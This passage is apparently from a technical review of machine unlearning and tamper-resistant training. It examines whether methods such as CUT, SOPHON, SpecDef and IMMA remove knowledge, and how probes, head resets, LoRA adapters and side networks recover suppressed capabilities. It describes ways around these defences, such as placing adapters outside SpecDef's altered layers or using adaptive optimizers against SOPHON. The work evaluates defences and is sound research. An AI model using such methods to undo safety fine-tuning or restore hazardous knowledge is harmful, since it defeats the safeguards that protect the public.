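*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee et al., 2026) measures how long the features survive and proposes a mechanism. Luo and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial grammar whose rules they knew completely. Each symbol expands into one of several interchangeable pairs of symbols, and four levels of expansion produce a 16-token sequence. In the main experiment, every symbol had six possible expansions. After pretraining, they deleted three of the six and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the rest.

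They measured how often the model used deleted rules in the sequences it generated, and whether it still treated deleted and kept expansions of a symbol as synonyms. To test the second, they replaced a kept expansion in the input with a deleted one and compared the activations before and after. The use of deleted rules soon fell from one half to nearly zero, but the activations for the two expansions stayed almost identical until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps. Throughout that time, the model could still use deleted rules in its input to predict what came next. A linear probe for the underlying symbol showed the same pattern.

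Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the weights move. The gradient that suppresses the deleted rules keeps pointing the same way, so after t steps at learning rate η the weights have moved a distance proportional to ηt. The features for reading deleted rules degrade only because random variation between training batches shifts the weights. These random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows as η√t. To cover a distance D, steady movement takes a number of steps proportional to D/η, and random movement a number proportional to (D/η)². With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression should take ten times as many steps and the loss of the features a hundred times as many. The measured curves fitted both predictions over a tenfold range of learning rates.

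Luo and colleagues also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already unlikely enough. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the features decayed on the same schedule as before, as expected if random drift is the cause.

The pattern also appeared in natural language. Luo and colleagues pretrained an eight-layer transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, and its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after that. If they brought French back into the training data before the deterioration began, the model recovered it immediately, but if they did so afterwards, it relearned French much less readily. They found similar separations only in limited cases with code-writing models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

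If this account is right, a developer who stops fine-tuning once the unwanted behaviour is gone will usually stop while the features are still present. The account covers fine-tuning on a narrower range of data, with no loss term that acts directly on the features. Some unlearning methods include such a term, and the probe results for one of them were very different.

### Probes that found almost nothing

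Li and colleagues probed Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B after applying Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), an unlearning method introduced together with WMDP. CUT had reduced Yi-34B's accuracy on hazardous biology from 76.3% to 30.9%. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to choose between the four answer options on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, and tested it on the other half. None of the probes did much better than guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that CUT does more than hide the information superficially.

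CUT acts on the features through its loss. For hazardous text, it pulls the activations h′ at one chosen layer towards

h + cv

where h is what the original model computed, c is a constant, and v is the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it. A second term keeps the activations for harmless text close to their old values.

A linear probe could easily correct for this shift alone. If h′ were exactly h + cv, then w·h′ + b would equal w·h + (b + cw·v), and changing b would restore the old predictions. CUT uses several vectors v, one per keyword, and picks among them at random. The average loss is then lowest when every activation vector is shifted by the average of these vectors, which changing b can also cancel. If the probes failed because the information was gone, the shift alone cannot explain the loss. Training may have ended far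 from this target, or the shift may have put the activations outside the range that later layers can handle. The probes may also have had too few examples, since half of WMDP is a small training set for features with thousands of dimensions.

Some of the low scores also don't measure the effect of unlearning. CUT updates only three layers, so the layers before them compute exactly what they did in the original model. A probe that fails on those earlier layers would have failed before unlearning too.

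The evidence is clearer at the last layer. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered about two thirds of the biology questions correctly. It computes its answers by multiplying its final activations by a matrix, which is a linear readout, so those activations must have contained the correct answers in linear form. After CUT, neither the model's own matrix nor a newly trained probe could recover many of them. Unless the probe failed because its training set was small, CUT removed most of the linearly readable information from the final features, whereas training on random answers did not.

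The knowledge might survive in some other form. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a model treated with a version of this method, it recovered quickly, which would be surprising if nothing useful remained in the weights.

### Facts that a probe can miss

A probe examines the activations at one place for one input, whereas knowledge is stored in the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed in a controlled experiment how much the knowledge a probe finds can differ from the knowledge the weights store. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six facts such as birth date, university and employer, and trained small language models on them from scratch. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Each model had been trained on the second half's biographies but not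 on any questions about them.

In the simplest version, every person had one biography and the facts always came in the same order. The models memorized these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning, they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. Larger models, longer pretraining and many different fine-tuning settings did not fix this. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

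Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where the facts were. They froze the pretrained model and trained a linear classifier on its last layer, together with a very small adjustment to the input layer. They applied the classifier at six positions in the biography, each just before one of the facts. When the model had been pretrained on a single biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the position directly before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to almost 100%. With five varied biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% from the first position on, where the text had given only the person's name.

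In the first case, the model had learned something like "the person with this birthday, from this city, who went to this university, works at this company" instead of linking the employer to the name. The employer therefore became readable from the activations only after all the earlier facts had appeared, and a question that gives only the name does not produce those activations. The models did answer 33% of questions about the birth date, an exception that fits this explanation because the birth date always came directly after the name.

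Rewording and reordering both raised accuracy. Five reworded biographies with their sentences in a fixed order brought it to 41%. Shuffling one biography's six sentences once gave 4.4%, but five different shuffles gave 70%.

A model may therefore still be able to recite a fact when given the beginning of the right document, even if a probe at the end of a question finds nothing. This matters most for facts that appear in only a few similar texts. It does not explain the CUT result at the last layer, because Zephyr-7B answered most of those questions correctly before unlearning, so the facts must have been accessible then.

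Models may also encode rare facts better from real training data than from the artificial biographies. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of language models whose public training data let them count how often a name occurred. They did not study suppressed knowledge, but their results are a useful baseline. On four-option questions about things whose names occurred exactly once, the seven-billion-parameter model was right 53.6% of the time, compared with 86.5% for frequent names. A linear probe for correctness scored about the same on both groups, 84.3 for rare names and 82.3 for frequent ones. Ye and colleagues caution that probe scores and accuracy are on different scales, so the 30-point difference between 84.3 and 53.6 has no direct meaning. But the model's accuracy dropped for rare names while the probe score did not, which suggests that the model had encoded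 rare facts better than it could use them.

Another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li may explain why facts seen so rarely were readable. When only some of the fictional people had varied biographies, accuracy rose significantly for the others too. Varied text about well-known subjects seems to teach a model to attach facts to names in general. Also, Ye and colleagues counted only exact matches of a name, so some of their "rare" facts may have appeared more often than they counted, in different wording.

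No one had tried to suppress anything in OLMo 2, yet its features held more information than its answers revealed. If a probe does better than a defended model's own answers, an evaluator should therefore check how large the difference was in the original model before attributing it to the defence.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

A probe with a high score is less useful to an attacker than the score suggests, because it only assigns one of a few labels to existing text. To use one on a hazardous question, an attacker needs labelled questions from the same field to train it and must also supply the possible answers, including the correct one. The probe can then help the attacker choose among those answers, but it cannot generate new ones, explain why an answer is right or indicate that the question was the wrong one to ask.

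Errors also accumulate when a plan requires many choices. A probe that is right on 65% of four-option questions, about as good as Zephyr-7B before unlearning, has a 0.65²⁰ chance, or about 1 in 5,500, of getting 20 such choices all right if its errors are independent. At 90% accuracy, the chance would be 12%. Both figures assume that someone has already broken the plan down into 20 well-posed questions, and knowing how to do that is a large part of the expertise that an attacker is likely to lack.

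A model can have the ability to choose an answer or the ability to write one without having the other. The Harry Potter model could pick the right trivia answers but avoided writing text with the books' names and details. The models trained on single biographies could recite every biography but couldn't answer questions about them. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a defended model could write if someone repaired it. It is better evidence of what an unlearning method has left behind, provided that the probe does about as well on the defended model as on the original and the answers can't be guessed from plausibility alone.

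## Resetting the last layers and training again

A linear probe only chooses among answers that someone else supplies. An attacker who wants the model itself to work again can re-initialize and retrain its head. If an image classifier's head is one linear layer, retraining it on frozen features produces a linear probe with one output per class. Most of the evidence below comes from image classifiers, where the researcher knows which class the model was meant to forget and can retrain the head with very little compute.

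### What a reset keeps

Deng and colleagues list three starting points for the attacker: the complete released model, the model with its final layer re-initialized, and the model with its last few layers re-initialized. The attacker separately chooses whether to train only the new layers or the whole network.

Training the old layers alongside a new head has a drawback even on an undefended model. Suppose the head is a single matrix W that turns the features z into class scores Wz. Let p be the predicted probabilities, and y a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With the usual classification loss, the gradient that passes back to the old layers is

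∂ℓ/∂z = Wᵀ(p − y)

Since W starts out random, this gradient first pushes the features in arbitrary directions.

Training the old layers also brings back any numerical obstacle they contain, such as SpecDef, and resetting the top layers is unlikely to remove it. Suppose SpecDef alters five layers, each in a different, randomly chosen block of a 32-block language model, and an attacker resets the top eight blocks. The chance that the reset covers all five altered layers is about 1 in 3,600, so at least one almost always remains.

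Resetting more layers has a benefit and a cost. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it can discard information about a label Y but cannot add any:

I(z₁; Y) ≥ I(z₂; Y) ≥ … ≥ I(zₙ; Y)

A deeper reset gives the new layers access to at least as much information as a shallower one, possibly including some that the defence removed in later layers. But the remaining old layers have done less to make this information usable, so the new layers need more training examples. If the attacker resets every layer, the "features" are the raw input and the attack is the same as training from scratch. Resetting only the final layer keeps almost the whole model. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer has 5,130 of roughly 11 million parameters.

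### Classifiers that forget in their last layer

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of a new head. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and ships, then used several unlearning methods to make it forget one class. They repeated this for each of the ten classes and averaged the results. For comparison, they trained a reference model from scratch on the other nine classes.

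They then measured accuracy on test images of the forgotten class in three ways. The first used the model's own output. For the second, they froze the features and trained a new linear classifier on the full training set, including the forgotten class. For the third, they averaged the features of each class's images and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average, which requires no gradient descent.

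| Model | How it was made | Own output | New linear classifier | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | trained on all ten classes | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained reference | trained from scratch on nine classes | 0.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| Fine-tuning only | further training on the nine retained classes | 47.7% | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Random-label | training with random labels on forgotten images | 0.0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
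| SalUn | the same, limited to the most relevant weights | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| UNSIR | damage with error-maximizing noise, then repair | 0.5% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| SCRUB | imitating the original on retained images and diverging from it on forgotten ones | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| NegGrad+ | raising the loss on forgotten images, lowering it on the rest | 0.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| SVD | suppressing directions typical of the forgotten class, without training | 0.0% | 61.8% | 34.5% |

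Six of the seven unlearning methods removed the class almost perfectly, judging by the models' own outputs, and kept accuracy on the other nine classes above 91%. With a new linear classifier, the random-label and SalUn models came within two points of the original model's accuracy. Random-label unlearning resembles the random-answer training of Zhang and colleagues in language models, and it also left the features largely intact.

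Even a model retrained without the class reached 77.4% with a new classifier, because features learned from nine kinds of object are useful for recognizing a tenth. The other results in the new-classifier column should be compared with this reference. By this measure, SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD left no more usable information about the class than retraining did. Only the models well above 77.4% clearly retained extra information. Random-label and SalUn exceeded it by about 15 points, with a standard deviation of three to five points across the ten classes.

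The difference is clearer in the new classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes. On the reference model, adding the tenth class lowered that accuracy from 94.7% to 90.5%, presumably because the classifier put some images from the nine classes in the new one. On the random-label model, it fell by only 0.3 points. The random-label model's features separated the forgotten class from the rest, which the reference model had never learned to do.

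Accuracy on the forgotten class alone can be misleading, because a classifier that assigns images to that class too readily will miss few of its members. For one forgotten class of CIFAR-100, the new classifier scored 85.2% on the reference model and only 75.0% on the original model, although the original had trained on the class. But accuracy on the other 99 classes fell by 1.9 points on the reference model, or about 190 test images. If the classifier assigned most of those to the forgotten class, it put roughly twice as many wrong images as right ones there.

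The gap was much wider with more forgotten classes and a harder dataset. Gao and colleagues removed 20 of the 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes from a larger network, a ResNet-50. Five methods reduced the network's accuracy on these classes to below 10%. A new linear classifier then reached between 54.7% and 61.1% on the resulting models, compared with 66.1% on the original and 30.4% on the retrained reference. All five methods, including NegGrad+ and SCRUB, which had seemed thorough on CIFAR-10, left far more information about these classes in the network than retraining would have.

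The test is much less informative if the network has already learned about the class from other data. Gao and colleagues also used vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Leaving a class out of the fine-tuning had little effect on the features. A new classifier reached 97.7% on the reference and 98.2% on the original, leaving almost no gap in which to detect retained knowledge.

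### How one vector can hide a class

Gao and colleagues explain the result with neural collapse, a pattern that often appears when training continues until a classifier makes almost no errors on its training images. The features of each class gather tightly around their average. The class averages spread out until they are all equally far apart, and the classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's average. Choosing the class with the highest score is then the same as choosing the class whose average is closest to the image's features.

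An idealized case with ten classes shows how easily a model in this state can seem to forget. Measure the averages μ₁, …, μ₁₀ from their common centre and scale each to length 1. They sum to zero, and every pair has the same inner product c, so

0 = μ₁·(μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ₁₀) = 1 + 9c

and c = −1/9. Let the weight vector for each class equal its average. An image of class 1 has features μ₁, so it scores 1 for its own class and −1/9 for each of the others.

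If we reverse only the weight vector of class 1, images of class 1 score −1 for class 1 and −1/9 for every other class, so the model never classifies them correctly. Images of every other class still score 1 for their own class, and their score for class 1 rises only from −1/9 to 1/9, so the model still gets them right. Accuracy is zero on the forgotten class and perfect on the rest, yet the features have not changed. Training a new head on these features recovers the class, as does computing the class averages.

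Gao and colleagues prove that NegGrad, the basic version of NegGrad+, leads to a solution of this type if the class averages stay fixed during unlearning. The forgotten class k ends up with the weight vector −(1 − γ)μₖ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The vector for each retained class i becomes proportional to αμᵢ + βμₖ, so it tilts towards the forgotten class, and the model assigns some of that class's images to class i.

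In real networks the features can move, so they measured how far each weight vector had turned away from its class average:

‖wₖ/‖wₖ‖ − (μₖ − μ_G)/‖μₖ − μ_G‖‖

Here μ_G is the overall average. The distance stayed small for the retained classes and grew considerably for the forgotten one. They call this feature-classifier misalignment, and their unlearning method counters it by tying the weight vectors to the class averages.

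In another experiment, they ran all seven methods again but let each change only the final layer. On CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten, every method brought the model's accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less, and accuracy on the other nine stayed between 93.1% and 94.5%. These results were usually slightly better than when the same method could change the whole network. The models would score very well on an unlearning test that measured only outputs, even though their features were still those of the original model, on which a new linear classifier scores 94.0%.

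The order of events in training also fits. When Gao and colleagues applied random-label unlearning to the airplane class, the model's own accuracy on airplanes dropped to nearly zero within the first few updates, but the accuracy of a new linear classifier barely changed for the rest of the run. Luo and colleagues also found that the behaviour disappeared long before the features did in small language models.

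### With fewer examples and deeper resets

Gao and colleagues trained the new classifier on every training image of the forgotten class, which may be why it did so well even on the reference model. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, used far fewer images. They replaced the heads of several unlearned CIFAR-10 models with random ones, froze everything else, and trained the new heads on a random 2% of the training data (about 1,000 images). The reference model's accuracy on the forgotten class was at most 41%, while models unlearned with Random-label, SalUn and Bad-T (which trains the model to imitate a deliberately bad teacher) all exceeded 82%.

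The two teams trained their own models, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the pattern makes sense. A new head trained on thousands of labelled images can learn to pick out a class that the features represent poorly, whereas one trained on about a hundred mostly has to rely on a separation that already exists. Jeon and colleagues mapped the features in two dimensions and found that the forgotten images were scattered over several clusters in their reference model but still formed their own group in the random-label and SalUn models. A small training set is therefore a better test of what a model has kept, and it is also more realistic for an attacker with little data.

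Jeon and colleagues also built an unlearning method meant to fool the usual tests. The method, head distillation, freezes all the features and trains only the head to copy the original model's predictions with the forgotten class ruled out. This took 6.2 seconds, while the five methods they compared it with took about 30 to 60 times as long. Although everything below the head was identical to the original model, head distillation came closest of the six to the retrained reference on a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether an image was in its training data. It also ranked second on how similar its predictions were to the reference's.

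For their proposed metric they carried out deeper resets. They cut the network after each of its main blocks in turn, froze everything below the cut, re-initialized everything above it, and trained the new part to tell images in the forget set from all others. From its success they estimated the mutual information between the features at the cut and membership of the forget set. Writing Iᵤ, Iᵣ and Iₒ for the estimates from the unlearned, reference and original models, they define

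IDI = Σ(Iᵤ − Iᵣ) / Σ(Iₒ − Iᵣ)

where both sums run over the blocks. A score of 0 means that the features contain as much information about the forget set as those of the reference, and 1 means as much as those of the original. Head distillation scores exactly 1.

On CIFAR-10, random-label scored 0.83 and SalUn 0.94, in line with the results for new heads. SCRUB scored −0.06, so deeper resets revealed no more on average than they did in the reference. The scores changed when Jeon and colleagues made a ResNet-50 forget five of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K. SalUn dropped to 0.34, SCRUB rose to 0.52, and continued training on the retained images fell from 0.67 to 0.10. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a method that cleared the features of one network will do so in another.

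The index is also an imperfect measure of what an attacker could gain. It sums over all the blocks, so a surplus at one depth can cancel a deficit at another, but an attacker needs only one good place to cut. Each estimate is also a lower bound, since it depends on how well the new layers trained.

A method that needs no new training supports the same conclusion. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 random classes of ImageNet-1K from a ResNet-50 and compared the features using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether images with similar features in one network also have similar features in another. All the unlearned models were more similar to the original than to the retrained reference. The methods that did best on output accuracy did not do best on this measure.

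This is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than a successful new head. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, while the reference starts from new random ones, so the unlearned model would probably stay closer to the original even if it had lost everything about the 100 classes. Kim and colleagues also point out that randomly chosen classes often resemble retained ones, so features useful for the forgotten classes can survive because the retained classes use them too. They therefore propose forgetting classes that resemble those of a later task, where real forgetting should visibly change the features.

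### A defence that prepared for a reset

Unlike the unlearning methods above, SOPHON was designed to withstand an attacker who trains a new head. The simulated attackers that Deng and colleagues used during training included ones with a re-initialized final layer. They pretrained an image network on ImageNette, ten easy classes from ImageNet, and tried to prevent anyone from adapting the network to CIFAR-10.

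They compared it with the undefended network and with non-transferable learning (NTL), an older defence that makes a network misclassify the restricted images and moves their features away from those of the permitted ones. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs (passes through the training data). A network of the same design trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and random guessing gives 10%.

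| Released model | No reset, train everything | Reset the final layer, train only that layer | Reset the final layer, train everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.8% | 44.5% | 85.1% |
| NTL | 84.4% | 56.2% | 86.7% |
| SOPHON | 15.2% | 10.4% | 13.3% |

NTL failed against all three attacks, and its new head scored almost 12 points higher than the undefended network's. One likely reason is that NTL trains on images from the restricted dataset, so the network adapts to them even as it learns to misclassify them. NTL also moves the restricted images' features away from those of the permitted images, but this doesn't make the restricted classes harder to tell apart.

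SOPHON resisted all three, but it lowered accuracy on the permitted task by 3.4 points. Unlike the last-layer unlearning methods, it must also have changed the features for CIFAR-10 images in a way that hinders training a readout. If it had changed only the final layer, a new head should have reached 44.5%, as on the undefended network, but it reached 10.4%.

The main comparison used gradient descent with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. Deng and colleagues then tried three adaptive optimizers, which scale the step for each weight by the size of its past gradients, so that weights with tiny gradients still move. With Adam, accuracy was still 10.0% after ten epochs, then rose to 23.2% after 15 and 50.2% after 20, when most of the experiments ended. Deng and colleagues continued these runs for another 30 epochs, and accuracy reached 75.6% with Adam and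 78.8% with Adadelta.

By the standard that Deng and colleagues set in advance, this is a partial success for the attacker, who gets better results than training from scratch but worse results than fine-tuning the undefended model. They put the gain over training from scratch at 10.1 to 13.4 points, about half the advantage that pretraining gave the undefended network under the same optimizers. They also estimate that the attacker needs about ten times as many epochs as training from scratch. SOPHON thus made fine-tuning take more computation, as intended, but an attacker who kept training could still benefit considerably from the pretrained network.

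The defence also failed badly in some runs, which the averages obscure. With Adagrad, the third adaptive optimizer, final accuracy averaged 49.8% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points. In a separate test of learning rates, accuracy at the highest rate averaged 39.2% after only 20 epochs, with a standard deviation of 34.8 points, which is possible only if at least one of the five runs exceeded 50%. The undefended network averaged only slightly more at this rate, 41.9%. Deng and colleagues consider the rate too high for fine-tuning in general, but an attacker could still use it by keeping the best of several runs.

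All of these longer and more successful runs trained the whole released network without resetting any of it. They show that useful weights survived, but not whether the frozen features at the last layer survived.

### Erased features or badly scaled ones

The 10.4% for a new head could mean that the last-layer features no longer distinguish the CIFAR-10 classes. It could also mean that gradient descent was too slow to use the differences that remained. Suppose the features of every CIFAR-10 image have the form

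z = a + εs

where a is the same for all images, s depends on the class, and ε is a small number. If ε is zero, no readout can work. If it is 0.01, the classes are still perfectly distinct, but under squared loss gradient descent learns the readout's weight on s about 10,000 times more slowly than with ε = 1. In both cases accuracy would remain near 10% for all 20 epochs.

An evaluator can tell these cases apart by subtracting the average from the features and rescaling them before training, or by solving for the best linear readout directly, as in the example with one very large feature in Section 2. Deng and colleagues report neither. Their results for other restricted datasets are ambiguous in the same way. After 20 epochs of training the whole network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy was 19.6% in every run, which is the share of test images that show the most common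 digit. The network was giving the same answer to every image. This would happen if its features had collapsed to a single point, or if they differed too little for training to use them. The success of adaptive optimizers on CIFAR-10 somewhat favours the second explanation, though those runs could also have rebuilt the features from lower layers.

Even the undefended network is a poor baseline for a new head here. Its accuracy of 44.5% is well below the 62.7% from training from scratch, because features trained on ten ImageNette classes are not especially good for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was also still rising, by 2.7 points over the last five epochs, so the head had not finished training. A fully trained head might score noticeably higher on all three networks.

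Deng and colleagues list resetting the last few layers as an option but report results only for resetting the final one. Resetting more layers would be informative, because the SOPHON model still classifies 96.2% of ImageNette images correctly, so its early layers must compute useful features of photographs, at least for that dataset. If those features are also useful for CIFAR-10 images, training new upper layers on them could recover much of the benefit of pretraining without updating the weights that SOPHON made difficult to train.

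These experiments also differ in what was suppressed. The networks of Gao and colleagues had learned the forgotten class and then appeared to lose it. The ImageNette network had never been trained to classify CIFAR-10 images before SOPHON was applied, so the defence suppressed its ability to learn the task quickly.

### What would change in a language model

All of these results come from image models, and three differences make it risky to carry them over to a defended language model.

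A language model's head is much larger than the ResNet-18's. In a model with 4,096 activations per token and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the output matrix has about 131 million weights, compared with 5,130 in the ResNet-18. An attacker who resets it must teach the model to produce every token again, including technical terms that rarely appear in any small dataset. A multiple-choice test needs only the rows for A, B, C and D, but a head with only those four rows cannot write text.

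The defence also acts in a different place. Gao and colleagues found that much image unlearning ends up in the final layer, so replacing that layer removes the unlearning. The CUT method of Li and colleagues changes three layers well before the output, and replacing the output matrix would leave those changes intact. The attacker would have to reset those three layers as well, and probably every layer above them, since the later layers were trained to work with their original activations.

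The main drawback of a deep reset is that it may delete what the attacker is trying to recover. An image classifier can recognize a forgotten class from shapes and textures that its lower layers compute for every image. But a fact such as a person's employer cannot be worked out from general skills, and if a language model stores it in the weights of an upper layer, re-initializing that layer destroys it. The mutual-information inequality does not rule out this loss, because it implies only that lower layers keep more information about the input, and the answer to a factual question is usually not in the input.

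A test of a deep reset in a language model would therefore need to apply the same reset and later training to the undefended model as a control, which the image experiments mostly lacked. If both models then performed equally badly, the reset might have destroyed the knowledge in both, and the test would provide little evidence about the defence.

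## Adapters, side networks and learned inputs attached to a frozen model

Re-initializing a layer risks destroying the knowledge stored in it. An attacker can avoid this by freezing every released weight and training only an added component. This component may be a small correction to a weight matrix, a separate network that takes the model's activations as input, or a few vectors placed in front of the prompt. How much a defence interferes with training depends largely on where the component connects to the model.

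### A low-rank correction

LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to it, so that the layer computes

(W + BA)z

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r, the rank, is small. With r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as W.

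B starts at zero and A at random values, so the model's output is unchanged at first. Let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for this matrix. The adapter's gradients are then

∂ℓ/∂B = GAᵀ and ∂ℓ/∂A = BᵀG

On the first step, the gradient for A is zero, so only B changes. The gradients for A and B both contain G, the gradient for the full weight matrix, so a defence that makes G tiny or enormous at some matrix does the same to the gradients of an adapter on that matrix. For example, the gradient-flattening half of BECON should carry over to LoRA at the start of training.

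After training, the attacker can add BA to W to get a model of the original size and shape. Full fine-tuning could in principle reach the same weights, but LoRA follows a different training path, and the defences in Section 2 mostly work by affecting that path.

### Where the new part connects

SpecDef is the easiest defence to analyse because its changes cancel exactly. As Section 2 explained, the stretched matrix W′ magnifies the effect of an adapter on the compensating layer C by up to α. Because CW′ = W, an adapter on W′ instead gives

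C(W′ + BA)z = Wz + CBAz

and here C shrinks the contribution in the stretched directions and leaves it alone in all the others. In Section 2's two-activation example, raising one entry of C by 0.001 doubled the first output, but raising the same entry of W′ by 0.001 alters that output by only one part in a million. If SpecDef stretches 25 directions out of 4,096, an adapter on W′ should train almost as well as one on the original matrix. For a single pair and small updates, then, the instability comes from training C.

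An adapter can also sit elsewhere in the network, taking in the activations at some layer and adding its own output a to them. Write J for the Jacobian of the frozen layers above that point, the matrix that gives the change in the final output f for a small change in the activations. The gradient that reaches the adapter is

∂ℓ/∂a = Jᵀ ∂ℓ/∂f

SpecDef leaves J unchanged, for the reason given in Section 2, but TAR and SOPHON do not guarantee this. If they have trained the upper layers to give nearly the same output regardless of the activations, J is close to zero and the adapter learns very slowly. Moving the adapter closer to the output puts fewer defended layers above it, but also lets it use less of the model's later computation.

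A side network avoids J altogether. It takes activations from one or more frozen layers, processes them in layers of its own and adds the result to the model's final scores:

f(x) + s(z₁, …, zₙ)

The gradient passes only through the side network s, so the attacker doesn't need to run a backward pass through the large model, which also saves memory. A readout is the smallest side network, and a larger one that scores every token can generate text. A defence can still hinder a side network by removing information from the features or scaling them badly, although the attacker can rescale them, as with a readout. A large side network can learn a lot from the attacker's own data, so its success is weaker evidence that the frozen model already had the capability.

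| New part | Frozen layers its gradient passes through | Effect of SpecDef | How TAR or SOPHON might still hinder it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on an altered layer | all later layers | can diverge if it is on C, little effect if it is on W′ | small or misleading gradients, damaged features |
| Adapter elsewhere | all later layers | none, apart from rounding error | small or misleading gradients, damaged features |
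| Side network | none | none, unless it takes its input from inside a pair | damaged or badly scaled features |
| Learned input | the whole network | none, apart from rounding error | small or misleading gradients, damaged features |

### LoRA on a model with SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues tested a LoRA attack on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The attack trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Each run ended when a classifier judged more than 60% of the answers harmful or when the model broke down, defined as a doubling of its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text). Without SpecDef, the attack succeeded after an average of 580, 236 and 193 steps at the lowest, middle and highest learning rates.

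With SpecDef at α = 10,000 on five layers, every run broke down at all three rates, usually by the first check at ten steps. At α = 1,000, all runs broke down at the highest rate, but only some did at the other two. At the lowest rate, the runs ended after 16 steps on average, with 67% of answers judged harmful. That percentage is somewhat unreliable because the classifier sometimes labels broken text as harmful, but Rosati and colleagues themselves count α = 1,000 as a failure of the defence.

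The adapters were on the two main feed-forward matrices in layers 7, 15 and 24, which Rosati and colleagues chose to cover the early, middle and late parts of the network. They do not say whether SpecDef had altered the same layers, but the speed of training suggests that it had. An adapter outside the altered pairs would have had its usual gradient and needed about 580 steps at the lowest rate, whereas these runs ended after 16. Five layers drawn at random from the model's 24 would miss all three adapter layers 48% of the time, so an overlap could not be relied on to happen by chance.

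These experiments therefore probably tested LoRA in the one position where SpecDef should be able to disrupt it. Rosati and colleagues also found that altering a single layer was not enough to resist LoRA, which makes sense if an attacker's adapters can easily miss that layer. An attacker could also avoid the altered layers deliberately, since anyone who inspects the weights can see the inserted layers and the huge singular values. According to the algebra, adapters placed elsewhere should train as they do on the undefended model, and an experiment that varied only their position could test this.

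### Bringing back erased images

Developers also erase concepts from image generators. Rosati and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight generator with 860 million parameters, that other researchers had fine-tuned to stop producing nudity. They evaluated it on prompts for which the original generator had produced nudity every time. The attack trained LoRA adapters on 50 explicit images.

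SpecDef was compared with IMMA, a 2024 defence by Zheng and Yeh. Like TAR and SOPHON, IMMA simulates an attacker's fine-tuning while training the model. The table gives averages over three runs for the attacked models.

| Model | Images with nudity, out of 205 | Separate detections of nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 205 | 346 |
| Concept erased | 32 | 59 |
| Concept erased, then LoRA | 119 | 311 |
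| Concept erased, IMMA, then LoRA | 62 | 128 |
| Concept erased, SpecDef, then LoRA | 0 | 0 |

LoRA brought nudity back in more than half of the images, and the number of detections almost returned to its original level. IMMA halved the number of affected images, but there were still about twice as many as before the attack. (The written procedure mentions 200 generated images where the table has 205, a discrepancy too small to affect the comparison.)

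The erased model had produced 32 such images before anyone attacked it, so a defence that only prevented learning would have left SpecDef's count near 32. The count of zero more likely means that the generator had stopped producing recognizable people at all. Rosati and colleagues count such a collapse as a successful defence, which is reasonable for a developer who wants the attack to fail, but it doesn't show that the erased concept was removed from the weights.

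SpecDef also had to alter many matrices in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. At α = 10,000, altering one of these 48 matrices left 103 affected images after the attack, altering five left 83, and altering 25 or all 48 left none. At α = 1,000, altering 25 still left 53, and only altering all 48 left none. At α = 100, the defence hardly changed the number of affected images. With five matrices altered at that strength, detections averaged 420, more than in the original generator, although the runs differed widely. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that a model with weak or sparse SpecDef can produce more harmful images than one without it.

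The results were similar for artistic style. An earlier team had removed Van Gogh's style from the generator, and LoRA training on 20 images restored it within ten epochs, with or without IMMA. With SpecDef, the generated images still bore little resemblance to the Van Gogh references after 50 epochs. A collapsed generator would also score low on resemblance, so this test also can't distinguish between blocked relearning and a collapsed generator.

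### Defences trained against full fine-tuning

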